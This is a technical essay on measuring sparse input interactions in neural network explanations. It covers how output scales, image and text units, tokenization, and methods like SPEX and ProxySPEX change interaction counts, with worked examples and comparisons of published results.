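To check whether students acquire their teachers' interactions, they used a fixed percentage, taking the strongest 10 percent of effects in each model for each input. Before distillation, the overlap was 20 to 22 percent in the three students reported in the main text, about twice the 10 percent expected by chance. After distillation with six methods, it was 21 to 32 percent, and it rose in 17 of 18 cases. So even after distillation, most of the student's strongest interactions are not among the teacher's strongest.

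### How the output scale creates or removes interactions

These rules all apply to effects already calculated on some output scale, and whether an interaction exists can depend on that scale. Suppose the log odds of the correct answer are −4 with two words masked, and unmasking each word adds 2. The log odds are then −2 with one word present and 0 with both. The corresponding probabilities are 0.018, 0.119 and 0.5, so the two words interact in probability but not in log odds.

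| Output scale | Effect of each word alone | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 2.00 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Logarithm of the probability | 1.89 | −0.46 |

The joint effect is zero in log odds and negative in log probability, but in probability it is almost three times as large as either word's own effect. A 5 percent threshold counts two interactions in log odds and three in both probability and log probability, although the network and its behaviour are the same.

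A joint effect can also appear in log odds but not in probability. If either of two words alone raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3 and both together raise it to 0.5, the pair has no joint effect in probability. In log odds, each word has an effect of 1.35 and the pair has a joint effect of −0.50.

Log odds are a sensible default because independent pieces of evidence for or against an answer add up on this scale. They also avoid the joint effects that appear in probabilities only because a probability cannot exceed 1. But with more than two possible answers, log odds can introduce other joint effects. Zhang, Ren and Lou mention that researchers may instead use the logit, a network's raw score for an answer before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

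Suppose there are three possible answers, each with a logit of 0. One word raises the logit of the first wrong answer by 4, and another word raises the logit of the second wrong answer by 4. The two words have no joint effect on any of the three logits, but they have a joint effect of 2.65 on the log odds of the correct answer, because either word alone makes the correct answer unlikely and adding the other changes little. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so such effects may be common.

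For answers of several tokens, researchers must also choose how to combine the token probabilities. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues add up the log odds of all target tokens. Wang and colleagues take the geometric mean of the token probabilities and convert it to log odds. If an answer has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the first method gives 11.0 and the second gives 2.2. Longer answers will tend to have stronger effects under the first method, and under dataset normalization they may set the maximum used for all other answers. The two methods also respond differently to one uncertain token. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, the first method gives 4.6 and the second gives 0.86.

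## Patches, object parts and superpixels

An image has no words to serve as input units, so a researcher must choose the units before counting interactions. Ren and colleagues, who reported averages of 29 to 51 interactions per sentence, think this choice matters little. They describe their proof of sparsity as "agnostic to the selection of input variables" and support this with an experiment on handwritten digits.

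### Larger regions on handwritten threes

The experiment used images of the digit 3 from MNIST, a standard dataset of 28×28-pixel images. Li and Zhang had marked small regions of 3×3 pixels on each digit, based on key points of its shape. Ren and colleagues enlarged these regions to 5×5 and then 7×7 pixels and plotted a strength curve for each size. Because the three curves looked similar, Ren and colleagues concluded that size did not clearly affect sparsity, but they gave no counts.

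The paper also doesn't state how many regions each version had, but enlarging regions doesn't change their number, so it almost certainly stayed the same. The test therefore varies how much of the image the researcher can mask, not how finely the image is divided. Ten regions contain 90 pixels at the smallest size, or 11 percent of the image. At the largest size they contain 490, or 63 percent, if they don't overlap.

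These percentages overstate the change, because the digits are white on black and the baseline value is also black, so masking a background pixel changes nothing. If a stroke is three pixels wide, a 3×3 region centred on it contains 9 stroke pixels and a 7×7 region contains about 21. The 7×7 region therefore masks a little over twice as much of the digit, although its area is about five times as large.

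The similar curves are evidence that sparsity doesn't depend on using very small regions, but they don't show what would happen if a researcher divided the same digit into 5 or 15 units.

### What merging does to the effects

The effect of dividing an image more coarsely follows from the interaction formula. Suppose a researcher merges some of the original units and leaves the others as they are. If Q is a set of units in the new division, its effect is

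J(Q) = Σ I(S), summed over all sets S of original units that touch every unit in Q and no other new unit.

Here S touches a new unit if S contains at least one of the original units inside that new unit. The earlier effects for "too bad" as a single phrase were calculated this way. The effect of the phrase alone is −0.1 − 2.1 − 0.2 = −2.4, and its joint effect with "not" is −0.1 + 3.4 + 0.9 = 4.2.

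The proof uses exact reconstruction. Masking everything except the units in Q gives an output equal to the sum of the original effects inside Q, including that of the empty set. Grouping these effects by the new units they touch turns this into the sum of J(P) over all sets P inside Q. Only one set of effects can reconstruct every output this way, so J must be the interaction effect for the new division.

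Each original effect contributes to exactly one new effect, so merging cannot increase the number of non-zero effects or the sum of their absolute values. It can still increase the number of salient interactions, because a relative threshold falls when the strongest effect shrinks. The table shows two invented inputs with units a, b, c and d. Effects not listed are zero.

| | Effects of a and b reinforce each other | Effects of a and b cancel |
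|---|---|---|
| Original effects | a: 1, b: 1, ab: 1, c: 0.1, cd: 0.12 | a: 2, b: −1.9, c: 0.08, d: 0.06, cd: 0.05 |
| Effects after merging a with b | ab: 3, c: 0.1, cd: 0.12 | ab: 0.1, c: 0.08, d: 0.06, cd: 0.05 |
| Cut-off at 5% of the strongest | 0.05, then 0.15 | 0.1, then 0.005 |
| Salient interactions at that cut-off | 5, then 1 | 2, then 4 |
| Salient interactions at 2% of the output change | 5, then 3 | 5, then 4 |

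When the effects reinforce each other, merging combines three interactions into one and raises the cut-off enough to exclude the two weaker interactions that involve c. When the effects cancel, the strongest effect falls from 2 to 0.1 and three weak interactions become salient, although c and d are unchanged.

The last row instead uses a threshold based on the change in output between the fully masked and unmasked inputs. Merging doesn't affect either input, so this threshold stays the same. The count can still rise, because several effects just below the threshold can add up to one above it. But it no longer rises or falls only because the strongest effect has changed.

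Enlarging a region, as in the experiment on handwritten threes, also merges units, because the region absorbs a ring of pixels that had been part of the background. Suppose the region has an effect of 1, the ring has an effect of 0.5, and their joint effect is −0.9. With the ring left visible, the small region has a measured effect of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The enlarged region has an effect of 1 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. Individual effects can therefore change a great deal between region sizes even if the sorted curves look alike.

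### Dense functions that look sparse with fewer units

Merging units can hide a complete lack of sparsity. The parity function of ten units has 386 salient interactions. If a researcher merges the units into five pairs, the number of units present is always even, so the output never changes and every interaction effect is zero.

The logarithm function, which has diminishing returns, is a less extreme example. At the 5 percent threshold, all 1,023 of its possible interactions are salient with ten units, and all 31 are salient when the units are grouped into five pairs. The function is equally dense in both cases, but 31 could be described as "a few dozen", so a count means little unless the number of possible interactions is also given.

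Coarser units also have the advantage of suppressing noise. Noise is strongest in the effects of large sets, and fewer units form fewer large sets. The next table extends the earlier estimate for ten units, in which the outputs had errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the cut-off was 0.2.

| Units | Possible interactions | Expected to pass through noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | about 0.1 |
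| 10 | 1,023 | about 143 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 2,600 |

A higher count with finer units can therefore mean either that the network uses more detailed patterns or that more noise has passed the threshold. Allowing for small changes to the outputs should remove some of this noise.

### What a single unit can conceal

The formula works in the other direction too. Suppose a network that recognizes faces assigns an effect of 1 to an eye when the whole eye is one unit. If a researcher divides the eye into quarters, the number of interactions depends on how the network uses them:

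| What the network needs | Effects among the quarters | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| All four quarters | 1 for the full set | 1 |
| Any quarters, each adding a quarter of the total | 0.25 for each quarter | 4 |
| At least two quarters | 1 for each pair, −2 for each set of three, 3 for all four | 11 |
| At least one quarter | 1 or −1 for every set | 15 |

The effects in each row add up to 1, so a researcher who treats the eye as a single unit would see no difference between these networks. Whether a finer division gives more interactions depends on the network and cannot be predicted from the coarse count.

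The numbers multiply when the divided units interact. Suppose a network responds only if it sees both eyes, and it can recognize an eye from any quarter of it. With two whole eyes as units, there is one interaction. With eight quarters, there are 15 × 15 = 225, all of the same strength. OR interactions reduce the 225 to three: one with an effect of 1 for the quarters of each eye, and one with an effect of −1 for all eight quarters. Extracting OR interactions can make the count much less sensitive to how the input is divided, at least for patterns like this one.

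Moving a patch boundary can change the order of an interaction without changing the count. If the boundary between two patches runs through an eye and the network responds only to the whole eye, a single-unit effect becomes an interaction of order two. The network then seems to combine two pieces of evidence when it uses only one feature.

### The units in published image studies

In most of their image and point-cloud experiments, Li and Zhang used human-labelled object parts as input units. For motorbikes, the dataset had six kinds of parts: gas tank, seat, handle, light, wheel and frame. They split the wheels into front and back and the frame into front, middle and back, which gave nine units.

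This refinement raised the number of possible interactions from 63 to 511. One illustrated interaction combines the light, the front wheel and the middle of the frame, and it had a positive effect on all five motorbikes shown. With the original six parts, it would have been one of 21 effects that add up to a single effect for "light, wheel, frame". Another example, "handle, front wheel, front frame", usually had a negative effect. With six parts, that effect would have been summed with 20 others into the effect for "handle, wheel, frame".

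Li and Zhang could compute the counts for six parts without running the network again, because the 512 masked versions they needed for nine parts already include every way of masking whole wheels and whole frames. The same is true of any exact calculation, so a study that reports one count could also report counts for several coarser divisions with almost no extra computation.

The bird images have eight labelled parts: head, neck, throat, wing, tail, leg, belly and breast. Like the face parts, these have the same meaning in every image, so one can check whether a combination such as "left eye, nose" is salient in many faces. A patch in a fixed position has no consistent meaning because it may contain an eye in one photograph and a wall in the next.

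Labelled parts may also favour sparse results. People divide objects into pieces that make sense to them, and a network trained on human categories may respond to similar pieces. Any complicated interactions within a cheek or a wheel are then merged into a single effect. This is a sensible way to explain a decision to a person, but the resulting count only describes how the network combines familiar parts and leaves out how it recognizes them.

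For photographs from ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues divided an early feature map instead of the image. A feature map is a grid that a network computes from the image, with several values at each position. They left out a narrow border, divided the rest of the map into 25 blocks and chose ten of them. To mask one of these ten blocks, they replaced all its values with a fixed baseline vector. The other 15 blocks and the border always stayed visible.

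The dimensions they give show how much remained:

| | VGG-16 | ResNets |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 112×112 | 56×56 |
| Border removed on each side | 1 | 3 |
| Size of each block | 22×22 | 10×10 |
| Share of the map in the ten blocks | 39% | 32% |

Even the "fully masked" version keeps 61 to 68 percent of the feature map. The network may still recognize the object from the rest, in which case the interactions account for only the additional evidence in the ten blocks. Strong activation in an early layer also doesn't reliably indicate importance, because early layers respond mainly to edges, colours and textures. A patterned curtain could be selected ahead of a plain but important part of the object.

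Neighbouring blocks also share information, because each value in the feature map depends on a small area of the image and these areas overlap at the edges of the blocks. Masking one block therefore leaves some of its information in the blocks around it. This probably matters little for blocks of this size, but it is another difference from masking pixels.

In an appendix, Li and Zhang also tested superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. They divided the face images using SLIC, a common algorithm that clusters pixels by colour and position. They then computed interactions for two networks that detect eyeglasses, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

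They report that the interactions were "still sparse" and that some of the strongest matched recognizable patterns, such as two eyes or half a face. The evidence is again a normalized strength curve. They don't give the number of superpixels or of salient interactions, so a reader can't compare the result with the count for nine labelled parts.

That comparison would have been easy for ResNet-18, which they analysed with both kinds of units. But it would not have isolated the effect of the units' shape, because SLIC divides the whole image while the labelled parts leave out the background. They also describe the superpixel interactions as transferable between images. Transferability is harder to check for superpixels than for labelled parts, because the third superpixel in one face may not match the third in another.

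### What other masking methods show about units

Research on LIME, a widely used explanation method, compares image units more systematically. LIME masks random combinations of units and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. The linear model gives each unit one importance score and has no interaction terms, so the results are only indirect evidence about interaction counts. But they show how strongly an explanation can depend on the way the image is divided into units.

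*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four superpixel algorithms on biological images. The areas LIME selected as relevant varied strongly between algorithms. Compact-Watershed agreed best with the areas people had marked, and Quick-Shift, LIME's default, agreed least. Agreement with people doesn't show that an explanation is accurate about the network, but the variation is a problem for a researcher who wants to describe the network rather than the superpixel algorithm.

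In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) ran a larger experiment that changed the shape of the units but kept their number about the same. They compared a 7×7 grid with SLIC set to 49 segments, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They combined these divisions with five formulas for calculating importance and several ways of choosing what to mask. To score an explanation, they removed the pixels it ranked lowest and, separately, the pixels it ranked highest, and compared how much of the network's confidence remained.

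How the image was divided had a significant effect on the scores, while the formula usually had little. With 4,000 or 8,000 random masks per image, the average scores for four formulas ranged only from 24.0 to 25.8 percent. The formula mattered more with only 50 random masks, when the averages ranged from 6.8 to 16.0 percent. Interaction studies with ten units avoid this sampling problem because they run all 1,024 masked versions, but they still have to choose how to divide the image.

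In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) studied a network that sorts scanned documents into categories such as invoices and forms. They compared superpixels with grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around pieces of text. They also combined the boxes with grids covering the rest of the page. The table gives some of their averages. Repeatability is the rank correlation between explanations from repeated runs, and R² measures how well the linear model fits the network's outputs on masked pages. The insertion score is high if the network's confidence rises quickly as the most important units are restored to a masked page.

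| Units | Repeatability | R² of linear model | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one unit | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 4×4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 30×10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

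The R² column is the most relevant to interactions. The network always gives the same output for the same masked page, so any variation that a linear model of the units can't reproduce must come from joint effects. These account for at least 43 percent of the variation when the units are text boxes plus the rest of the page as a single unit, and at least 78 percent when the units are SLIC superpixels. The choice of units can therefore make the same network, on the same kind of documents, appear to depend mostly on single units or mostly on combinations of them.

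These percentages don't show how many interactions there are, because most of the unexplained variation could come from one strong interaction or from thousands of weak ones. Telnoff and colleagues also measured the network's output as a probability, which can create joint effects that would not appear in log odds. And a linear model with more units has more coefficients to fit to its own sample, which inflates R² for finer divisions. This may be why Quickshift has a higher R² than SLIC despite being much less repeatable.

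The two divisions with text boxes and no grid lines show that the insertion score can depend heavily on what the researcher leaves visible. Adding the rest of the page as a single maskable unit hardly changed R², but it reduced the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18. This is probably because the test then starts from a completely black page, on which the network can't make much use of the first few pieces of text.

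Telnoff and colleagues also examined a known flaw in the dataset. Many documents contain identification codes that reveal their category, and networks learn to rely on them. LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important unit in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, a code region appeared among the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71.

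They attribute this to coarse superpixels that mix the code with the surrounding background. The merging formula suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, because merging a code with blank paper changes the code's effect only if masking the paper has an effect of its own. Masking the paper may have an effect here, since the masks were black and the paper is usually white. A rank of 71 also means that SLIC had divided the page into at least 71 pieces, which is not especially coarse.

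Another possible cause is that SLIC splits some codes between superpixels. Suppose a code spans three superpixels and the network can read it only when all three are visible. In an unweighted linear fit to all masked versions, each piece would receive a quarter of the importance that the whole code would have as one unit. An interaction analysis would find one interaction of order three at full strength. If this is what happened, interactions would reveal the shortcut more reliably than single-unit importance, but testing this exactly on 71 units would require far too many masked versions.

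Segmentation models, which outline the objects in an image, offer a compromise between hand-labelled parts and superpixels. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) describes a version of LIME that uses Segment Anything, which can outline many kinds of objects, and arranges the segments in a hierarchy, so an object can be one unit at one level and several parts at the next. The paper reports that these segments are more recognizable than those produced by conventional algorithms. Such a hierarchy would suit interaction counts well, because the effects at each coarser level can be calculated from those at the finest level with the merging formula.

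### How far sparsity is independent of the units

As Ren and colleagues note, their theorem doesn't specify what a unit is. A researcher can apply it to pixels, patches or parts, as long as the network's average outputs satisfy its assumptions. But those averages depend on how the input is divided. For example, the parity function violates the assumption that the average output never falls as more units are present, but satisfies it once the units are merged into pairs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every division meets its assumptions, or that the divisions that do will give similar numbers of interactions.

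The experiments support a weaker version of their view. Strength curves fall steeply for labelled parts, for three sizes of region on handwritten digits, for superpixels on faces and for blocks of a feature map, so hand-labelled parts are unlikely to be the only cause of sparsity in image networks. The LIME results don't contradict this, since an explanation can change completely when the image is divided differently and still be sparse both times.

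Differences in input units make it harder to treat a particular number of interactions as a property of the network. None of the image studies reports how the count changes when the same images are divided more or less finely for the same network. The experiment with larger regions comes closest, but it kept the number of units fixed, and its results are available only as curves.

Zhang and colleagues may already have the data for a better test. When they merged the 25 blocks into 13 units to check their theorem's assumptions, they ran the network on all 8,192 masked versions but used the outputs only to calculate averages. The same outputs would give an interaction count for 13 units and, after further merging of neighbours, for 10, 7 or 5. With a fixed absolute threshold, it would be strong evidence for a stable set of patterns if the count stayed near 40 from 13 units down to 7. If it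 fell from 400 to 40, they would still need to find out how much of the drop came from noise.

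## Words, tokens and counts over hundreds of units

Text is already divided into words, but language models read tokens, and a word can be one token or several. Researchers have masked tokens, words, phrases and whole sentences. Most have kept to about ten units, because an exact calculation requires the model's output for every masked version of the text. Two methods from 2025 estimate interactions among hundreds of units, but their counts refer to a different quantity from the AND and OR effects discussed so far.

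### Whole words and hand-picked phrases

Shen and colleagues masked whole words in inputs to OPT-1.3B by replacing them with the padding token, a placeholder without meaning. They treated "hepatitis B" as a single unit, although it is two words. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues picked ten meaningful phrases from each prompt by hand, each one or more tokens long. Lou and colleagues instead picked ten meaningful words at random.

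Merging words into a phrase can change the count considerably. One sentence in Shen and colleagues' paper ends "as described by Newton's laws of", and the model predicts "motion". The listed effects include 5.99 for "laws", 3.73 for "Newton's" and 1.10 for the two together. If "Newton's laws" were one unit, the merging formula would give it an effect of 10.82. Three interactions would become one, and the cut-off, which is 5 percent of the largest effect, would rise from 0.30 to 0.54. "Force", at 0.61, would still pass, but unrelated effects between 0.30 and 0.54 would no longer be counted.

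Picking phrases by meaning also removes some of the clearest interactions. Both Shen and colleagues and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* illustrate interactions with the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. A person choosing phrases by hand would probably make "green hand" one unit, which would turn the interaction into a single-unit effect. As with labelled object parts in images, the count then leaves out how the model processes each unit.

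Some parts of a text, such as line breaks, are not words. In another of Shen and colleagues' examples, OPT-1.3B is given a text saying that Mike's mum has three kids, two of whom are Luis and Drake, and it wrongly names the third as Drake. The researchers traced the error to a line break before "Mike's", and the model answered correctly without it. None of the five interactions they list for this error includes the line break, so a reader could not have found the cause from the list alone.

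For similar sentences in which the model predicts the same word, the average overlap between interactions, weighted by strength, was 0.57 for the five strongest in each sentence and 0.42 for the 30 strongest, on a scale from 0 to 1. A count of a few dozen interactions therefore probably includes many that a small change of wording would alter.

### What splitting a word into tokens does

Different models split words into tokens differently. Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B keeps it as one token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* gives this as the reason for using words as units, since the same question would otherwise have a different number of units in each model. Masking still differed between models, because masked words were replaced with an "unknown word" token in Llama-2-7B but with a padding token that also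 marks the end of a text in many Qwen models.

When tokens are the units, some masked inputs show only part of a word. A sentence of ten two-token words has 20 tokens, which can be masked in about a million ways. Only 1,024 of these leave every word either complete or fully masked, and the rest contain at least one word fragment.

These fragments can have effects of their own. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", and a model scores a review as follows (the numbers are invented):

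| Visible part | Output | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | – |
| un | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| happy | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| unhappy | −2.0 | −3.3 |

Switching from whole words to tokens replaces one effect of −2.0 with three effects, the strongest of which has size 3.3. If no other effect in the review is stronger, the 5 percent cut-off rises from 0.10 to 0.17, and an unrelated word with an effect of 0.12 no longer counts. The effect of 1.5 correctly describes how the model responds to "happy", but that word never appears in the review. Much of the joint effect of −3.3 only cancels this response, which masking created.

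As with image parts, splitting a word into tokens doesn't always add interactions. The count stays the same if the "s" in "Elements" has no influence. It also stays the same if a model recognizes a rare name only when all four of its tokens are present, but the name's interaction then has order four instead of one.

None of these studies counts interactions for the same model and text using two different units. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* comes closest, with a further experiment on open-ended questions that left uninformative words visible and merged related words into phrases. Its conclusions about which models are more sensitive to formatting stayed the same. But the task changed along with the units, and the conclusions are about changes in interactions, not the number of interactions.

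A direct test would need little new computation. Chen and colleagues ran BERT on film reviews of 15 tokens, using all 32,768 masked versions of each. When a review contains a word split into several tokens, those versions include every way of masking whole words, so the same outputs could be used to count interactions with either tokens or words as the input units.

### The units in SPEX and ProxySPEX

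Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, introduced an algorithm that can explain a model's output on inputs with about 1,000 units. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of model runs roughly tenfold. Both papers mention tokens as possible units, but none of their text experiments uses them:

| Material | Unit | Units per input in SPEX | Units per input in ProxySPEX |
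|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Sentiment) | word | 8–2,047 | 256–512 |
| Questions about a paragraph (DROP) | word | 32–1,023 | 256–512 |
| Questions about several articles (HotpotQA) | sentence | 8–127 | 64–128 |
| Altered trolley problem | word | one short puzzle | – |
| Question about a photograph | cell of a 6×8 grid | 48 | – |
| Photographs with captions (MS-COCO) | 48 image patches and each caption word | – | 60–85 |

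What counts as a word depends on the tokenizer. Kang and colleagues split their texts with the default tokenizer of NLTK, a standard software library. It separates punctuation marks, so a comma can be an input unit, and it divides "don't" into "do" and "n't".

The choice between words and sentences as input units determines which interactions SPEX can find. In the altered trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, but GPT-4o mini usually answers as if they were in danger. SPEX found that an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. These words are spread over three sentences. If the units were sentences, the effect of these words would be only one part of the three sentences' joint effect.

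Sentences suit HotpotQA better because every question in the experiment can be answered from at most three of them. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction contained exactly the sentences human annotators had marked as necessary.

### Fourier coefficients and AND effects

SPEX and ProxySPEX calculate Fourier coefficients instead of AND effects. For a set of units T, the coefficient F(T) is half the difference between two averages: the average output over all masked versions in which an even number of the units in T are present, and the average over those with an odd number. The coefficient is large if the output depends on whether the number of units present from T is odd or even. The coefficient of the empty set is the average output.

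Like the interaction effects, the full set of coefficients reproduces every output exactly:

v(x_S) = Σ (−1)^(|S∩T|) · F(T), summed over all sets T,

where |S∩T| is the number of units in T that are present. The two descriptions contain the same information but can differ greatly in length. The table gives the number of non-zero terms for four patterns among five units, including the term for the empty set.

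| Pattern | AND effects | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if one particular unit is present | 1 | 2 |
| 1 if all five are present | 1 | 32 |
| 1 if at least one is present | 31 | 32 |
| 1 for an even number present, −1 for an odd number | 32 | 1 |

A single AND pattern among five units becomes 32 Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/32, and a single parity pattern becomes 32 AND effects, with sizes from 1 to 32. So "30 interactions" could mean 30 patterns in one description but only part of one pattern in the other.

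The gap is smaller for low-order interactions. If ten words have 40 AND effects (ten single words, 20 pairs and ten triples), there will usually be between 41 and 66 Fourier coefficients, depending on how many of the pairs inside the triples are already among the 20.

Kang and colleagues chose Fourier coefficients partly because they are much less sensitive to noise than AND effects. An independent error of 0.01 in each output produces an error of 0.32 in the AND effect of ten units but only 0.0003 in each Fourier coefficient, because the coefficient averages the 1,024 outputs instead of adding them up.

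The choice of description also affects what structure the model appears to have. Butler and colleagues report that strong Fourier coefficients are hierarchical. If a set has one of the strongest coefficients, the sets formed by leaving out one unit usually do too, at an average rate above 80 percent on their measure. They take this as a property of language models, and it makes ProxySPEX efficient. But a model with one AND pattern among five words, and no effects for any smaller set, would score 100 percent, because all 32 coefficients are equally strong. The finding is good evidence against isolated parity patterns, but it doesn't show that an AND interaction among five words usually comes with AND interactions among four of them.

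Both papers give a formula for converting Fourier coefficients into AND effects:

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), summed over all sets T that contain S.

Kang and colleagues describe this conversion as straightforward, and it is if every coefficient is known, but an incomplete set can give very wrong results. For example, if an algorithm finds 31 of the 32 coefficients of an AND pattern among five units, missing only the one for all five, the R² is still 0.97. After conversion, however, the five-unit effect disappears and 30 false effects appear among smaller sets, with magnitudes from 0.06 to 0.5. All 30 pass the 5 percent threshold, so the count rises from 1 to 30.

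### How the two methods decide what to keep

SPEX has no strength threshold. It chooses its masked inputs so that each measurement gives the sum of a large group of coefficients. The main experiments divide the coefficients into 256 groups in three ways. If one coefficient dominates its group, the signs of several related sums show which units it belongs to. SPEX keeps the coefficient if it can decode those units and the signs expected from them have a correlation above 0.9 with the measurements. It then subtracts the coefficient from its groups and repeats the search until it finds no more.

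SPEX therefore finds a coefficient if it stands out from the others in its group, regardless of how it compares with the strongest coefficient. It can find a weak coefficient if the rest of the group is close to zero, and may miss a stronger one that shares a group with another strong coefficient. With fewer groups, more coefficients would collide, and SPEX would probably find fewer of them.

ProxySPEX first trains a set of decision trees to imitate the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the strongest k, a number the researcher chooses. The smallest setting that Butler and colleagues tried, 500 trees with three levels of splits, allows up to 32,000 coefficients before this cut. They found that about 200 were enough to match the fidelity of the larger set for both film reviews and captioned photographs.

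### Counts beside fidelity

Kang and colleagues report the average number of coefficients that SPEX kept, along with its R² on 10,000 randomly masked versions of each input. The last column gives the R² of a model that uses only single-unit effects.

| Material | Units | Coefficients kept | R² of SPEX | R² of single units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 369.9 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
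| | 32–63 | 149.7 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| | 256–511 | 100.4 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 81.7 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 77.1 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| | 512–1,023 | 36.3 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 108.3 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| | 32–63 | 79.4 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| | 64–127 | 73.0 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

For film reviews, the count falls from 370 to 82 as the reviews get longer. The R² falls too, which means SPEX explains less of the variation, so the lower count doesn't show that longer reviews involve fewer interactions. The 29 percent of variation that SPEX misses in the longest reviews could come from thousands of weak coefficients.

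The result for the longest reviews is still good evidence of sparsity. A model with a separate effect for each of more than 1,000 words reaches an R² of 0.59, while SPEX reaches 0.71 with about 82 coefficients. If each coefficient involves at most five words, together they cover at most about 410 words, so most of the words in such a review don't appear in the explanation.

For the shortest reviews, which are the closest in length to the inputs in studies of AND effects, SPEX keeps an average of 37 percent of all possible coefficients, which is hardly sparse. Many of these coefficients must be weak, because simpler descriptions do almost as well. Kang and colleagues also fitted models that include every interaction up to a given order. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, the average R² was 0.84 up to order one, 0.96 up to order two, 0.99 up to order three and 1.00 up to order four. Counting the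 constant, a 12-word review has 13 terms up to order one, 79 up to order two, 299 up to order three and 794 up to order four.

These fits allow a fair comparison because AND effects and Fourier coefficients have the same number of terms up to a given order and the same best possible fit with those terms. They also provide a single-unit baseline, which Zhang and colleagues' R² of 0.997 lacks, although the network is different. For HotpotQA texts of 8 to 15 sentences, the same four fits gave only 0.38, 0.63, 0.77 and 0.84, so joint effects matter much more there than in the film reviews.

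At 32 to 63 units, DROP and HotpotQA give almost the same result, with 77 and 79 coefficients and an R² of 0.58 and 0.57. Both use the same model, but the units are words in DROP and sentences in HotpotQA. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the texts and questions differ. It could also mean that the fixed number of groups influences the count more than the units do.

The selection rule affects the count. For film reviews of roughly 256 to 512 words, SPEX kept about 100 coefficients, while ProxySPEX needed about 200 to match its larger set. Each analysed a DistilBERT model trained to classify reviews.

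The R² values for long texts also give little information about the unmasked text. A random mask hides about half the words. In a 1,000-word review, nearly all masks leave between 450 and 550 words visible, so the test contains almost no versions close to the full review. Kang and colleagues partly address this by starting from the full text and masking the units that SPEX considers most influential. For long texts, masking these units changed the output more than masking those chosen by single-unit methods.

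### Why the share of possible interactions misleads

Researchers often express sparsity as a share of all possible sets of units. Forty interactions are 3.9 percent of the 2^10 sets for ten units, but only 0.004 percent of the 2^20 sets for 20 units. Adding a unit that the model ignores halves the share, even though the model hasn't changed.

With hundreds of units, the share of possible interactions that are non-zero is no longer informative. Kang and colleagues note that only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent of SPEX's coefficients are non-zero. But a model that used every single word and every pair in a 1,000-word text would have 500,500 interactions, far too many for anyone to read, and these would still be only about 5 × 10⁻²⁹⁶ of the total. SPEX runs the model about 43,000 times on a text of that length and cannot determine more coefficients than it has runs, so the share would have been tiny for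 any model.

The shortest texts also dominate when shares are averaged over texts of different lengths. For film reviews of 32 to 63 words, the reported average share is 3.1 × 10⁻⁹. If one of the 20 reviews in this group had 32 words and 150 coefficients, it would account for more than half of that average.

### Comparing counts at equal fidelity

A better comparison would count the terms each description needs to reach the same fidelity, for example an R² of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The model, text, units, output scale and masked versions would have to be the same. For an AND pattern among five units, one AND effect fits perfectly, while a Fourier description needs 28 coefficients and a constant to reach an R² of 0.90. The difference in counts would then reflect how well each description suits the model rather than two unrelated stopping rules.

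Researchers should also report the error on the unmasked text. A description can have a high R² and still miss a ten-unit AND pattern, because that pattern is active in only one of 1,024 masked versions.

The published results allow only part of such a comparison. Zhang and colleagues report one point, 100 AND and OR interactions at an R² of 0.997, for ten or fewer units. Kang and colleagues report one point for each range of lengths, plus the fits by order. The 100 interactions for the large language models are not directly comparable with the 370 for a small review classifier, because the terms, units and outputs all differ. Butler and colleagues come closest to the proposed comparison by plotting R² against the number of coefficients kept, but only for Fourier coefficients.

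The error plots in Shen and colleagues' paper are hard to use for this purpose because their formula, as written, subtracts the average error among neighbouring outputs. An approximation that was always too high by the same amount would show no error.

Zhang and colleagues could make the full comparison without running their language models again. They already have all 1,024 outputs for each sentence, and these determine every Fourier coefficient exactly. The best k coefficients are the k largest, so computing the Fourier curve would take almost no work. Finding the best k AND and OR interactions is harder, but refitting the k strongest ones would give a good approximation.
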